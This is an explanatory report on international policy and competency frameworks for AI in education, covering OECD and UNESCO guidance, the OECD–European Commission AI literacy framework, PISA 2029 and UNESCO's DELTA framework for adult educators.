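The guidelines appeared in the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2023*, which compared national policies on digital education using a survey of governments, interviews and desk research. A companion report described 29 countries and jurisdictions. Eighteen of them supplied comparable information on generative AI, which Vidal, Vincent-Lancrin and Yun analysed in a separate chapter.

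None of the 18 had a regulation in force specifically on generative AI in education, though France and Korea had proposed one. Nine had published non-binding guidance. In nine, including Finland, Iceland and Sweden, schools set their own rules within national data protection law. These groups overlap, because a government can issue advice and still leave the decision to schools.

Officials from all 18 education systems reported that schools were already using generative AI. Their reports show that practice was well ahead of policy, but not how many teachers or students used the technology, because the officials described their systems in general terms.

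The published advice was mostly permissive. Guidance in seven countries and jurisdictions encouraged teachers to use generative AI, and in five it encouraged students too. Seven discouraged its use below a certain age, often by repeating the tool's terms of service. Four recommended only tools that a school had approved or provided.

A ban on generative AI would have been difficult to enforce for homework. Sweden reported that it did not allow such use, but Vidal and colleagues pointed out that schools would need detection software to enforce this, and few had any. Japan's temporary guidelines of July 2023 were more practical. For graded work, teachers were to tell students not to use generative AI and were to check whether students understood what they submitted. For ungraded work, students could use it if they verified their sources and recorded the tool and prompts they used.

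Seventeen governments also named their policy priorities. All of them included data protection, and 13 put it in their top three. Nine were concerned that students might lose skills, and only Hungary mentioned cost. UNESCO's guidance gave much more attention to the gap between countries that build AI and countries that only use it, probably because most of the governments in the OECD's sample were relatively rich.

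The wider *Outlook* recommended that governments use their buying power. For example, public purchasers could require educational software to exchange data with other systems (OECD, 2023). This can work when a ministry buys for thousands of schools, but not with free chatbots.

### Regulation, bargaining and human help

UNESCO put law first. Vidal and colleagues preferred clear guidance and, if governments did regulate, "adaptive" frameworks instead of "rigid restrictions". The OECD was open to some regulation, though. In its guidelines with Education International, it asked authorities to consider regulating the safety, effectiveness and bias of tools before schools adopt them. With hindsight, both approaches had a weakness, because laws take years and the technology changed faster, while companies can ignore advice. In a January 2026 blog post, the OECD took a firmer tone on at least one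 point, opposing any reuse of classroom conversations in commercial training data (OECD, 2026).

The OECD and Education International went further than UNESCO on teachers' influence. UNESCO wanted to train teachers and researchers and to protect their rights and the value of their work. The joint guidelines would also give teachers a part in designing tools and a say when authorities introduce important ones. Many people who teach adults would gain less from this, because part-time and freelance tutors often have no bargaining agreement. The EU platform's short summary of the 2026 *Outlook*'s policy recommendations includes privacy, safety, bias and transparency but not bargaining, although the *Outlook* itself may cover it.

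Both organisations wanted people to remain in charge. UNESCO's 2023 guidance made it a design principle that AI should extend human abilities and not "usurp" them. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation had already said that users should be able to ask for a human. The OECD and Education International described a more practical service, with someone to contact about an apparent mistake in an assessment or admission decision and a human alternative for high-stakes evaluations. The OECD's 2026 post kept the principle that machines should not make high-stakes educational decisions on their own. An adult rejected by a college's software also needs the earlier service, because a human may have approved the decision without speaking to the applicant.

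## AI competency and literacy frameworks, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 UNESCO advised governments to train teachers in generative AI and to include AI in school and vocational curricula. In 2024 it published two competency frameworks, which set out what teachers and students should learn about AI. The OECD and the European Commission released a draft of their AI literacy framework in May 2025 and the final version on 18 June 2026. All three frameworks are for schools, though many of the abilities they describe would be just as useful to adults.

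### UNESCO's frameworks for teachers and students

In 2022 only seven countries had frameworks or programmes on AI for teachers, according to Ludomag's *UNESCO releases the Artificial Intelligence Competency Framework for Teachers* (2024). *UNESCO AI competence framework for pupils*, a summary by the German university RPTU, dates the release of UNESCO's student framework to 8 August 2024. UNESCO launched the student and teacher frameworks at its Digital Learning Week that year (UNESCO New Zealand, *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers*). Like the 2023 guidance, both are staff publications. UNESCO meant countries to write their own versions, as Egypt later did.

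The teacher framework has five dimensions: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI foundations and applications, AI pedagogy, and AI for professional learning. Each dimension has one competency at each of three levels, which UNESCO calls Acquire, Deepen and Create, making 15 competencies in total. According to the abstract in the GCED Clearinghouse, the framework's principles include protecting teachers' rights.

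In the ethics dimension, teachers at the Acquire level learn the basic ethical principles for AI. At the Deepen level they apply those principles by using AI safely and responsibly, which includes respecting privacy and copyright. At the Create level they help write ethical rules for others. For example, a history teacher might first learn why pasting pupils' essays into a chatbot raises a privacy problem. She might then remove the names and check the company's terms before using the tool. Later she could help her school write a policy on pupils' work. Helping to write policy is a lot to expect of someone with a full timetable, so it makes more sense as a goal for a few teachers in each school than as a minimum for everyone.

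The student framework has 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. Its three levels are Understand, Apply and Create. In system design, students first learn to define a problem and judge whether AI is a suitable way to solve it, then to plan a system's structure, including its data and model, and finally to test the system and improve it in response to feedback. For example, a class that wanted to reduce food waste in its canteen might first ask whether tallying leftovers would be enough. If not, it could plan a system that predicts demand from past menus, then revise the system if its predictions were inaccurate.

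UNESCO counts each step as a separate competency, while the OECD and the Commission divide each of their 19 competencies into three levels. The totals of 15, 12 and 19 are therefore a poor guide to how much each framework covers.

### The OECD and European Commission's framework

The draft *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD, May 2025) contained 22 competencies for primary and secondary schools. CodeAI, an American non-profit formerly called Code.org, managed the project, did the research and wrote the draft, with advice from an international group of experts. The European Commission paid part of the cost.

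The PISA Governing Board, in which countries oversee the OECD's international school tests, approved the final version of the framework on the OECD's behalf on 8 April 2026. But according to a notice in the German edition, OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the opinions in it do not necessarily reflect the EU's official position. The framework is not binding, and it is not guidance on enforcing the EU's AI Act. Its licence lets anyone adapt it, as long as they credit the original and do not present the result as an official view.

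The definition of AI literacy begins with the "technical knowledge, durable skills, and future-ready attitudes" that people need to thrive in a world influenced by AI. TeachAI's *Do Our Students Have the Knowledge and Skills that Matter* still contains the draft definition, in which these enable learners to engage with AI, create with it, manage it and "design" it, while judging its benefits, risks and ethical implications. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* repeats the final definition, which replaces "design" with "shape". The new word also covers people who influence a system without building anything, such as a pupil who suggests that a school library's recommendation system should let readers correct it.

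The OECD and the Commission also distinguish AI literacy from the ability to use AI tools, explaining that using a tool does not by itself develop the knowledge and skills in the framework. This matters for adults because surveys often count how many people use AI, and someone may use a chatbot every day without ever checking its answers.

The 19 competencies in OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) fall into four areas:

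| Area | What learners should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Engage with AI | Recognise AI's role and influence; describe how AI works without spreading misconceptions; decide whether to accept, revise or reject its output; examine how recommendations can inform or narrow a person's views; compare systems' use of energy and resources; explain how AI can amplify bias; analyse whether a use of AI fits ethical principles |
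| Create with AI | Explore approaches that build on original ideas; develop and combine ideas with different AI systems; direct generative AI to give feedback and refine results; analyse how AI can protect or violate authenticity and intellectual property |
| Manage AI | Decide whether a task suits AI; choose a suitable type of AI; break a problem into parts and decide which to give to AI; monitor and evaluate the use of AI throughout |
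| Shape AI | Investigate what a system is for, whom it serves and where its limits lie; evaluate systems against criteria and test cases; design systems with attention to their data; improve systems for people's well-being |

Engage with AI comes first and is the foundation for the rest. Create with AI and Manage AI follow in parallel. Shape AI comes last because it is more technical, and some schools may need help from computer science teachers or outside partners. The competencies draw on 17 statements of knowledge, seven skills, such as critical thinking, and six attitudes, such as curiosity.

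Each competency has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, each with a classroom example. For the competency on judging AI output, learners at the basic level understand why and how to verify it. In the example, they compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught. At the intermediate level, they check output against trusted sources. For example, a class planning a tourist's visit to its town checks that the restaurants an AI system recommended exist and are still open, then considers whether a visitor would like them. Advanced learners must justify accepting, revising or rejecting the output. In the example, they check several AI-generated interpretations of a historical event against primary or secondary sources and argue for the one they would include in a report.

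The levels are not tied to ages or school years, because learners start with different experience. That makes the framework easier to use with adults than most school curricula are. A 60-year-old beginner and a 12-year-old could both start at the basic level, though the adult would probably prefer different examples.

The wording is not entirely consistent on whether to describe AI in human terms. Under one competency, advanced learners should explain AI systems without giving them human traits, since word choice affects how people understand them. But the subtitle of Create with AI describes AI as a "creative partner", and one of the seven skills is collaboration with AI, both of which arguably give AI human traits.

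### What changed after consultation

More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft between May and October 2025, through an online survey, focus groups and written statements. Eleven EU education ministries took part, including those of France, Poland and Spain. Teachers gave 41% of the survey responses, young people 3% and parents 1%.

Most respondents were favourable, OECD and European Union report, but they had several complaints:

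- The draft gave too positive a picture of AI's role in pupils' lives, and needed more healthy scepticism.
- Pupils needed more help to reflect on their own thinking, recognise manipulation and set limits, especially with chatbots that act as companions.
- Pupils should have more chances to make decisions about AI and to shape it themselves.
- The environmental costs of AI deserved more attention.
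- Teachers needed to see how each ability develops from one level to the next.

Rowe (2026) described the main changes in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, an article on the project's website. The authors added the three levels and gave more space to reflection, self-control and well-being. They included activities that teach ideas about AI without any AI tool, and made it clearer that refusing to use AI can be a responsible choice. In the final version, for example, advanced learners study screenshots of chatbots for features that may keep people using them, such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies.

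The project could not adopt every suggestion. The favourable reception is also weaker evidence than it may seem from the number of respondents, because people chose whether to answer the survey and the organisers recruited the focus groups through existing partnerships. Teachers with no interest in AI, or no time to take part, are probably missing.

The framework's evidence has a similar limit. It comes from literature reviews, interviews, focus groups and expert discussions. These methods can show that the competencies seem sensible to people who know the subject, but not that lessons based on them make pupils better at spotting a false answer.

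The authors called the evidence on generative AI as a teaching tool mixed. Pupils who use it may hand in better work, or seem to master ideas faster, without any lasting gain in learning. Teachers are also underprepared. In the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, about one in three used AI, and almost 40% had received training on it. The authors warned that adding AI literacy to teachers' duties without time and money for training would increase the pressure on them.

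### The planned PISA test

Every few years the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds, mainly in reading, mathematics and science. The 2029 round will include a new test of media and AI literacy. The Australian Council for Educational Research will lead the round in more than 90 countries and economies, according to its *Media releases* (2026).

In early 2026, the OECD published a first draft of the test's framework, *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026). It sets out five competencies: to reflect and act ethically, to access and use media and AI, to analyse and evaluate, to participate and collaborate, and to create. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues argued that media literacy and AI literacy depend on each other. Pupils who know how to question a newspaper may not realise that an algorithm chose which articles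 they saw, and those who understand the algorithm may still be unable to judge the articles.

Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy* describes an assessment in which students will work in simulated online environments that include social media and generative AI tools. In the draft's example task, a student receives instructions through a chat tool, reads a news page, and can then search for other sources and open them in new tabs. This should measure behaviour better than a multiple-choice question could, because many people know they should check a source but do not.

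The test will cover only part of the AI literacy framework. As Vargas-Madriz and colleagues explain, the framework helps inform the AI part of the test but goes into more depth on how different kinds of AI work and on uses outside the media. The test covers media more broadly, and its designers must also work out how to measure each ability. It will probably include little of Shape AI, which is hard to assess in a short test. National averages will not show whether the framework works, because pupils also learn about AI from friends, parents and their own mistakes.

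The year before, Claude Couture, Martini and Robertson (2025) objected to the whole plan in *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push*. They argued that policymakers were taking up AI literacy before they had a clear idea of what it involves, and that an international test could make it a priority without enough debate or evidence that schools need it. The draft framework partly supports them, since it describes AI literacy as a relatively new field without the established body of knowledge that media literacy has. A trial in many countries is one way to find out whether AI literacy can be measured at all, but governments may start teaching to the test before anyone knows.

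Adults have no equivalent, since the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills has no separate test of AI literacy.

### The three frameworks compared

| | UNESCO, teachers | UNESCO, students | OECD and European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Teachers, and officials who plan their training | School students, through policymakers, teachers and curriculum developers | Primary and secondary pupils, through teachers, school leaders, policymakers, course designers and parents |
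| Levels | Acquire, Deepen, Create | Understand, Apply, Create | Basic, intermediate and advanced for each competency |
| Ethics | A separate dimension | A separate area | Part of all four areas |
| Technical content | One dimension of five, on foundations and applications | Two areas of four, including system design | Mainly Shape AI, plus statements of knowledge about how AI works |
| Means of assessment | A reference for countries that design their own; no common test | No common test | Classroom expectations at each level; informs part of the PISA 2029 test |

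The frameworks differ most clearly in how they treat ethics. The OECD and the European Union argue that ethical questions cannot be separated from an understanding of AI systems, because the systems reflect human decisions at every stage. This is a good argument, but schools may find UNESCO's separate ethics competencies easier to manage, because an official can easily check whether a course includes them. When ethics is part of every lesson, each teacher may assume that a colleague has covered it.

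UNESCO's student framework is also the most technical of the three, and half its areas cover techniques and design. This suits a country that wants to train its own developers, a goal consistent with UNESCO's concern about dependence on foreign AI, but it is more than most adults need.

### An office worker checks a report

An office worker at a housing association has one day to check a 20-page report on tenants' repair complaints. A colleague wrote it with a chatbot. According to the report, complaints fell by 18% last year and a survey found that most tenants were satisfied. The report recommends closing one of the association's two repair depots.

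The OECD and Commission's competency on judging output fits this job closely. At the basic level, the worker knows that a figure stated confidently still needs checking. At the intermediate level, she compares the 18% with the association's own records and looks for the survey. At the advanced level, she has to defend her decisions. She might accept the number of complaints, revise the trend because the association changed how it counted them, and remove the survey because nobody can find it.

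The competency on monitoring AI use would help with the next report. Advanced learners set checkpoints, compare progress with criteria for success and, when something goes wrong, change what the AI system and the people do. The worker could suggest that a person check every figure against its source before anyone drafts recommendations, and that her colleague write them himself.

The framework's competency on bias might also prompt her to ask who complained. If tenants can only report repairs through an app, a fall in complaints could mean that older tenants have given up reporting problems. The skill of collaboration includes knowing which personal or sensitive information to keep out of an AI system, so she should ask whether her colleague pasted tenants' names and addresses into the chatbot.

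UNESCO's student framework would give the worker less practical help with the report itself. It covers AI system design, which she does not need. Its human-centred area encourages students to understand and assert their agency in relation to AI. In an office, this would support the view that she and her colleague are responsible for the report, whatever software they used.

The framework for teachers is the only one of the three for working adults, and in some ways it comes closest to her situation. It covers responsibility at work and learning throughout a career. A trainer could replace the AI pedagogy, which is irrelevant to her, with knowledge of housing and keep most of the rest. The progression in ethics would transfer well. She could first learn the principles, then apply them to tenants' data, and eventually help write her office's rules on AI.

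All three were written for schools, and their tasks differ from office work most in the conditions under which people do them. In the OECD and Commission's classroom examples, a teacher often supplies the AI output, the class discusses it, and pupils consult the school's guidelines. The office worker has a deadline and perhaps 60 claims to check by herself. She would do best to start with the claims that support closing the depot, since a mistake there would do the most harm. A school exercise with one historical event or one list of restaurants gives little practice in choosing which claims to check first.

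She also may not know who is responsible if the association closes a depot because of a false figure, whether she can refuse to approve the report, or whether her employer must give her time to check it properly. AI literacy lessons could prepare her to raise these questions, but the answers have to come from her contract, her employer's policies, her union and the law. She would also need somewhere to learn, and teachers like those for whom UNESCO later produced DELTA.

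### Are schools becoming testing grounds?

On 30 September 2026, Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, published *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds* in its online magazine. The full title also mentions "sites of extraction", meaning places from which companies collect data. The article is by Susan Robertson of the University of Cambridge and Michele Martini of the University of Naples Federico II, so it is best read as their argument rather than a formal position of the teachers' unions.

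Robertson and Martini accept that education systems have a duty of care to learners and teachers, and that AI frameworks ought to serve it. They question whom the frameworks serve. The frameworks might set firm limits that keep AI use safe and ethical, but they might also promote more use of AI, which would "feed the machine" with data about pupils. They examined UNESCO's two frameworks and the joint framework from the OECD and the European Commission because international organisations have considerable power over national policy, and the link with PISA adds to that power.

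The article is based on an analysis of texts. *Turning Schools into AI Testing Grounds and Sites of Extraction*, a conference paper by Robertson and Martini with nearly the same title, describes the method in its abstract as text mining and network text analysis, in which software finds patterns in a document's words and maps the connections between them. This can show which ideas a framework emphasises or neglects, but not what happens in schools. For that, a researcher would need to find out whether schools used more commercial AI after adopting a framework, and what data the companies then kept.

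The concern is still plausible, because a government that expects its 15-year-olds to face simulated AI tools in an international test has a reason to let them practise with real ones. The OECD and the European Union note that AI systems can collect data while people use them, and that training data may include private information that developers obtained without consent. Industry also had some part in the work, since the expert group included someone from the computer maker Lenovo until March 2025.

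The best reply to the article is in the framework itself, though it came out three months earlier and so is not a direct answer. Much of the framework goes against the idea that AI literacy means using AI more. Learners decide whether a task needs AI at all. At the advanced level, they analyse how companies and institutions may build and deploy AI to serve particular interests, which is close to what Robertson and Martini do. Rowe lists "when not to use it" among the decisions that learners should be able to make.

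The classroom examples are stronger evidence than these statements of principle. Fewer than ten of the 57 clearly require pupils to use a generative AI tool themselves. In most of the others, pupils discuss cases, look at screenshots or work with output that the teacher provides. One class learns how machines sort objects by directing a pupil who pretends to be a robot. Another moves between corners of the room to show which everyday tasks should involve AI. These activities produce no data for an AI company. A school could teach much of the framework without opening any pupil accounts, but it could also choose mainly activities that require them.

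The reply is weaker on data extraction. The framework teaches pupils to be careful about what they share, but even well-informed pupils have to use whatever system their school has bought. Their protection depends on data law and on the contracts that schools and ministries sign. The OECD's 2023 guidelines with Education International deal with such contracts directly. A ministry could adopt the AI literacy framework but ignore those guidelines, and teaching pupils about the risks would not stop suppliers from collecting their data.

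## UNESCO's framework for adult educators, 2022 to 2025

UNESCO wrote its 2024 framework for teachers with schools in mind, but many people who teach adults work elsewhere, as literacy volunteers, workplace trainers or evening-class tutors. In October 2025, the UNESCO Institute for Lifelong Learning and Shanghai Open University published DELTA, a framework for these educators that includes AI as one part of a wider set of digital skills. The A in DELTA stands for andragogy, the theory and practice of helping adults learn. The framework's political backing comes from a 2022 world conference in Marrakech, where governments promised adult educators better training and better pay.

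### The Marrakech Framework for Action

UNESCO has held a world conference on adult education every 12 or 13 years since 1949. The seventh met in Marrakech and online from 15 to 17 June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. The final report, the UNESCO Institute for Lifelong Learning's *CONFINTEA VII Seventh International Conference on Adult Education* (2023), lists 1,126 participants from 149 countries, including 49 ministers and deputy ministers. Member states had commented on a draft in an online survey that April. During the conference, a committee with members from Togo, Latvia, Austria, South Korea and Morocco added amendments to it.

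Representatives of 142 member states, together with civil society groups and other participants, adopted UNESCO's *CONFINTEA VII Marrakech Framework for Action* in 2022. The states affirmed that education, including adult education, is a fundamental human right, but they did not declare a right to lifelong learning. They invited UNESCO to start expert consultations and talks between governments on how to strengthen human rights rules in this area. The Framework therefore gave no new legal claim to, for example, a 50-year-old whose local college has no room in its literacy class. Civil society organisations, meeting the day before the conference, had wanted the state to bear the main responsibility for adult education. The Framework calls for a stronger government role, but it divides the cost among ministries, employers, local authorities and learners themselves.

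Governments committed to increasing public funding for adult learning and preventing cuts to existing budgets. They also endorsed spending benchmarks of at least 4–6% of GDP or 15–20% of public expenditure, but these are for education as a whole. Countries commonly spend as little as 2% of their education budgets on adults. A country that does so, and spends 5% of its GDP on education, meets the first benchmark while spending only 0.1% of GDP on adult learning.

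Governments made broad commitments on digital learning, promising to look for ways to narrow the digital divide, promote digital skills, and address concerns about privacy and ethics. They called equal access to digital learning, including for older adults, a "crucial prerequisite". AI appears in only one paragraph, where governments said its use for learning should build on UNESCO's 2021 ethics Recommendation. They also stressed the importance of face-to-face teaching, which adult educators can cite if a ministry wants to replace their classes with cheaper online courses.

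In a more specific paragraph on educators, governments committed to training adult educators before and during their careers, and to improving their working conditions, "including their salaries, status and professional development trajectories". The paragraph covers volunteer tutors as well as paid staff, and recognises competency frameworks as a way to make adult education more professional. A framework is much cheaper than a pay rise, and the Institute could produce one largely by itself, while only governments and employers could raise salaries. UNESCO is due to review progress in 2028.

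### From 118 competencies to 35

Shanghai Open University paid for DELTA. Two of the Institute's staff drafted it with Caitlin Bentley, who lectures on AI education at King's College London. A comparison of existing digital frameworks had shown that most were for teachers in formal education. Experts reviewed the first draft, from 2023, in a one-day online meeting and asked for a more clearly humanistic approach and for related skills to be grouped. The number of competencies rose to 118 in the second version.

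Expert reviewers and partner organisations liked the detail, but the people who had to put it into practice found it too complicated. In 2024, working groups from China, Egypt, Kenya and Uzbekistan tried out the second version at a workshop held in Shanghai and online. They wanted something simpler and had trouble translating the terms into local languages without losing their meaning. The published version has 35 competencies, fewer than a third as many as before.

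The working groups were also interested in training on particular software. The UNESCO Institute for Lifelong Learning and Shanghai Open University decided not to build the framework around it, because such training soon goes out of date and the groups' circumstances differed. The Chinese participants taught at open universities, the Egyptians ran literacy classes, the Kenyans worked in community learning centres, and the Uzbeks taught vocational subjects. A unit on one company's video-call software that suited the Chinese participants might have been useless to the Kenyans.

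A second workshop in 2025 brought in five more countries and confirmed that the shorter version was easier to use. The document is inconsistent about which countries took part. The introduction gives a total of nine, the acknowledgements omit Uzbekistan, and one passage names Indonesia where others name the Philippines. A researcher tracing DELTA's influence on national policy would need to confirm participation with the ministries.

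The name also changed. In January 2025, the T in DELTA stood for "teaching", not yet "transformative", according to *UNESCO Webinar Highlights AI’s Transformative Potential and Challenges for Lifelong Learning* (2025), a summary by the Slovenian Institute for Adult Education (ACS).

The three years of consultation probably made DELTA much more practical, but they provide less evidence that it works. The Institute reports what the working groups thought of the framework, but it doesn't report any measurements of what educators or their students learned.

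### Principles, growth stages and domains

DELTA has four core principles, which apply to every competency:

- Reflection and self-awareness: educators consider how their experience and beliefs affect their teaching and their use of technology.
- Application: they try out tools in their own setting and judge the results.
- Inclusion: they make learning accessible to people of every background and ability.
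- Digital ethics and freedoms: they use technology responsibly and protect learners' rights, well-being and autonomy.

The principles allow for using no technology at all. DELTA cites a study of distance learning for Māori students in New Zealand, where experienced educators first chose an online course. The students preferred group work and meeting in person, so the educators replaced the course with discussions based on video.

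DELTA has four growth stages for educators, adapted from a 1991 model by Gerald Grow: guided, interested, involved and self-directed. The stages describe how much help someone needs to learn a particular competency. A guided educator may need in-person lessons and individual coaching. An interested educator can follow an online course with a facilitator, and an involved educator can usually study alone, with occasional feedback. Self-directed educators set their own goals and influence how others around them use technology. The same tutor might be self-directed in running video calls and guided in using AI. The Institute intends the stages for reflection and planning, and warns against using them as high-stakes tests.

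As evidence that self-directed learning works, the Institute cites an analysis of 42 studies that found a moderate benefit for online achievement, and a review that found moderate gains in knowledge among health professionals. The second finding may not apply to literacy volunteers, since health professionals usually have employers and careers that reward further study. The Institute also cites contrary evidence that people who lack confidence online may feel overwhelmed by the amount of information there, especially when nobody is available to help.

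DELTA's competencies fall into four domains of practice. Instructional practice covers planning, teaching and assessing with technology. Digital empowerment is the largest domain and ranges from safe use of email to virtual reality and AI. Media and information literacy covers misinformation, privacy and the business models of social media. Transformative practice draws on the work of Jack Mezirow, who argued that adults can change how they see the world by examining their assumptions. This domain covers educators' own professional development and their part in changing how their institutions and communities use technology.

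| Domain | Competencies | Competencies that name AI | Sample training units | Units with AI in the title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional practice | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Digital empowerment | 17 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Media and information literacy | 5 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Transformative practice | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 35 | 5 | 37 | 5 |

Educators can take the domains in any order. The last unit in transformative practice, on digital transformation, was still "under development" when DELTA came out.

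### Deciding when to use AI

Educators with competency DE17, the last in the digital empowerment domain, can "reflect on how AI affects self-directed learning" and, on that basis, "decide when to use it" in their teaching.

The matching training unit, number 16, covers how people who direct their own learning use tutoring systems and generative AI, how to plan lessons and materials, and how to design assessments now that students have AI. Educators consider how AI may help or limit independent learning. They also practise writing prompts and use generative AI to create materials and assessments, which links the unit to two other competencies. The aim is for learners to develop critical thinking instead of depending on AI.

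For each growth stage, DELTA describes what an educator can do. It also lists readiness indicators, signs of how much support the person needs:

| Growth stage | What the educator can do | Readiness indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Guided | Use guided exercises to identify basic ways in which AI affects self-directed learning and teaching | Identifies how AI can increase or reduce learners' agency and critical thinking; recognises implications beyond immediate gains; understands AI's effects on judgement and problem solving; knows that responsible use requires long-term thinking |
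| Interested | Begin to recognise good and bad effects, and set personal learning goals | Evaluates how AI affects learners' autonomy in the local context; questions when support becomes dependence; explores the effects in relation to learners' goals |
| Involved | Reflect independently and adjust teaching in response to feedback | Designs activities with AI that strengthen autonomy; keeps evaluating and adjusting the use of AI |
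| Self-directed | Continuously analyse AI's influence, adapt to it, and design new approaches without outside guidance | No separate list |

A tutor who teaches unemployed adults to write job applications might find that most of them have started using a chatbot. At the guided stage, an exercise might help her see that a learner who has the chatbot write his whole letter gets a better letter but no practice. At the interested stage, she would consider which of her own learners could still write a letter without help. At the involved stage, she might have everyone write a first draft alone, ask the chatbot for criticism, and decide which suggestions to accept. A few weeks later, she could have them write a letter without AI to see whether their writing had improved. At the self-directed stage, she would keep revising the method as the tools changed, without waiting for further training.

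This progression is sensible, and any tutor could right away use the question of when support becomes dependence. Other indicators are too vague to help much. Almost anyone would agree that responsible use of AI "requires long-term thinking", so a trainer learns very little about a tutor who agrees with it.

The indicators show only what kind of support an educator needs, and the Institute acknowledges that they do not measure knowledge or skill. That is reasonable for a tutor planning her own study, but the national working groups also wanted to evaluate whether training had worked. A ministry would need another measure for that, such as observing lessons before and after a course. It would also need to be careful with DELTA's codes, since two media literacy competencies swap numbers between the appendices.

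### AI as a tool, a risk and a subject

Five of DELTA's 35 competencies name AI. Besides DE17, they cover writing prompts, judging bias in AI systems, designing learning activities with AI, and assessing how technologies such as generative AI affect an educator's own professional development. Five of the 37 training units have AI in their titles. Four more cover it briefly, including an introduction to technology that covers what AI is and a unit on intellectual property that includes AI-generated content. AI also appears in the readiness indicators for a few competencies that do not name it, such as handling learners' records.

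That is a modest share for a framework published almost three years after ChatGPT, but there is a good case for it. According to figures DELTA cites, about 754 million adults lack basic literacy, and some of their teachers have no reliable internet connection. One unit covers only radio and television, and it may be more useful than all the AI units together to a literacy teacher in a village with one shared phone.

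DELTA most often treats AI as a tool. In the unit on generative AI essentials, educators compare AI services, write prompts and evaluate the output. In Unit 16, they apply the same skills to lessons and assessments. In a third unit, they use generative AI for their own development, for example to summarise research or rehearse a difficult teaching situation.

All of these units address the risks, and two others focus on them. One deals with responsible AI, including social inequality and sustainability. The other covers deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and the effects of biased algorithms on democracy. The Institute also criticised policies on AI and lifelong learning for "prioritising efficiency over human development and agency" in its description of a January 2025 webinar, reprinted by ENETOSH (2025), a European network for training in occupational safety and health. According to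 ACS, Rebecca Eynon of the University of Oxford noted at the webinar that companies tended to dominate the discussion and often focused on employability.

AI gets the least attention as a subject that educators might teach to adults. Educators learn what AI is, how it can be biased and how to spot fakes. In one unit they also develop strategies to encourage critical engagement with AI systems. But teaching AI literacy is not among the competencies. DELTA takes its definition of AI literacy from UNESCO's 2024 framework for teachers, where it means a teacher's own ability to evaluate, choose and use AI tools. A tutor planning a six-week course for pensioners on how chatbots make mistakes would find plenty of useful material in the units, but would have to work out for herself what pensioners need to know and in what order.

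### The guides announced for 2026

The document published in 2025 is the first in a series. The Institute announced three companions for 2026:

- a customisation guide for policymakers, on translating DELTA, finding out what educators need, choosing competencies and delivery formats, and fitting the framework to national policies and qualifications
- a guide for adult educators, with an explanation of the framework and questions for reflection
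- a guide to developing the diagnostic, a self-assessment that helps educators set goals and find the units to match

Searches in early December 2026 found none of the three, though the Institute may have released them somewhere less visible.

The materials released at a conference in Shanghai that October did not include a DELTA guide, though the event would have been a natural occasion to publish one. The Institute organised the conference with Shanghai Open University and a sister body, the UNESCO Institute for Information Technologies in Education, according to the Chinese news report *2026数字化终身学习国际会议在上海举行* (任, 2026). Another Chinese report, *助力教师AI能力建设和智能教育工具构建，多项成果集中发布* (江, 2026), lists two research reports, four courses, four software tools and two evaluation guides released there by the university and the sister institute. One of the tools, a multilingual self-assessment that identifies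 gaps in teachers' AI skills and helps them plan how to fill them, is close to the planned diagnostic, but it belongs to a separate project and is for teachers in general.

The missing guides matter more to ministries than to individual tutors. Officials are encouraged to adapt the 35 competencies, but without the customisation guide they have little advice on which to keep. DELTA's open licence does at least allow any country to start adapting it without waiting for the guides.

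Individual educators can start with DELTA's five self-learning modules. *Digital competences frameworks for ALE* (2026), an article from the European Association for the Education of Adults (EAEA), also announces a self-paced online course based on the framework. A French translation, *Autonomisation numérique en vue d’un apprentissage tout au long de la vie* (2025), from the UNESCO Institute for Lifelong Learning and Shanghai Open University, should help in West Africa and other places where few tutors read English.

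### Time, contracts and equipment

DELTA's growth stages assume that an adult educator can keep studying. To do so, she needs time (preferably paid), a device, an internet connection, and enough job security to make the effort worthwhile. The evidence on working conditions suggests that many educators lack at least one of these.

Lack of time is the clearest problem. The UNESCO Institute for Lifelong Learning and Shanghai Open University report that participants from many countries at the 2025 workshop named heavy workloads and lack of time as barriers to professional learning. The working groups were small and not a random sample, but participants agreed despite coming from very different systems. DELTA encourages ways to increase educators' participation but does not specify paid study hours or how long its 37 units should take. The Institute also has a free course on digital skills for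 literacy educators, made with support from Huawei, with 11 units that take about two and a half hours in total, according to PNCU's *The UNESCO Institute for Lifelong Learning (UIL)’s New Multilingual Course*, a notice from Pakistan's national commission for UNESCO. A volunteer could finish this course in a weekend, but it can hardly cover as much as DELTA does.

DELTA describes a workforce that ranges from part-time volunteers to full-time professionals with degrees, and notes that many countries require no formal qualification. Progress through the stages might count towards promotion for a full-time college lecturer, but a tutor hired for one ten-week course at a time has no promotion to work towards, and her next employer may never have heard of DELTA. Access to training is also uneven. Only 44% of respondents to UNESCO's fifth global report on adult learning said that the quality of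 continuing training for adult educators had improved. The rest may include some countries where training was already good and stayed the same, but the result gives little reason to think that the system is ready to support 35 new competencies.

DELTA is better suited to places with poor equipment. Its first digital competency is to assess the technology available locally, and educators choose assistive tools partly by cost. The AI units, like any self-paced online course, are harder to use without a good connection.

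The greatest difficulty is at the first stage, where guided educators need the most help. DELTA recommends in-person teaching and coaching for them, which cost money. In Grow's original model, a teacher adapts to the learner at every stage. DELTA replaces much of that support with a diagnostic, reflective questions and self-learning modules, because adult educators have so few resources. This suits people who already study well alone. Beginners who lack confidence and don't have their own computer are the least likely to get through an online module without help, and in many places nobody has the job of helping them.

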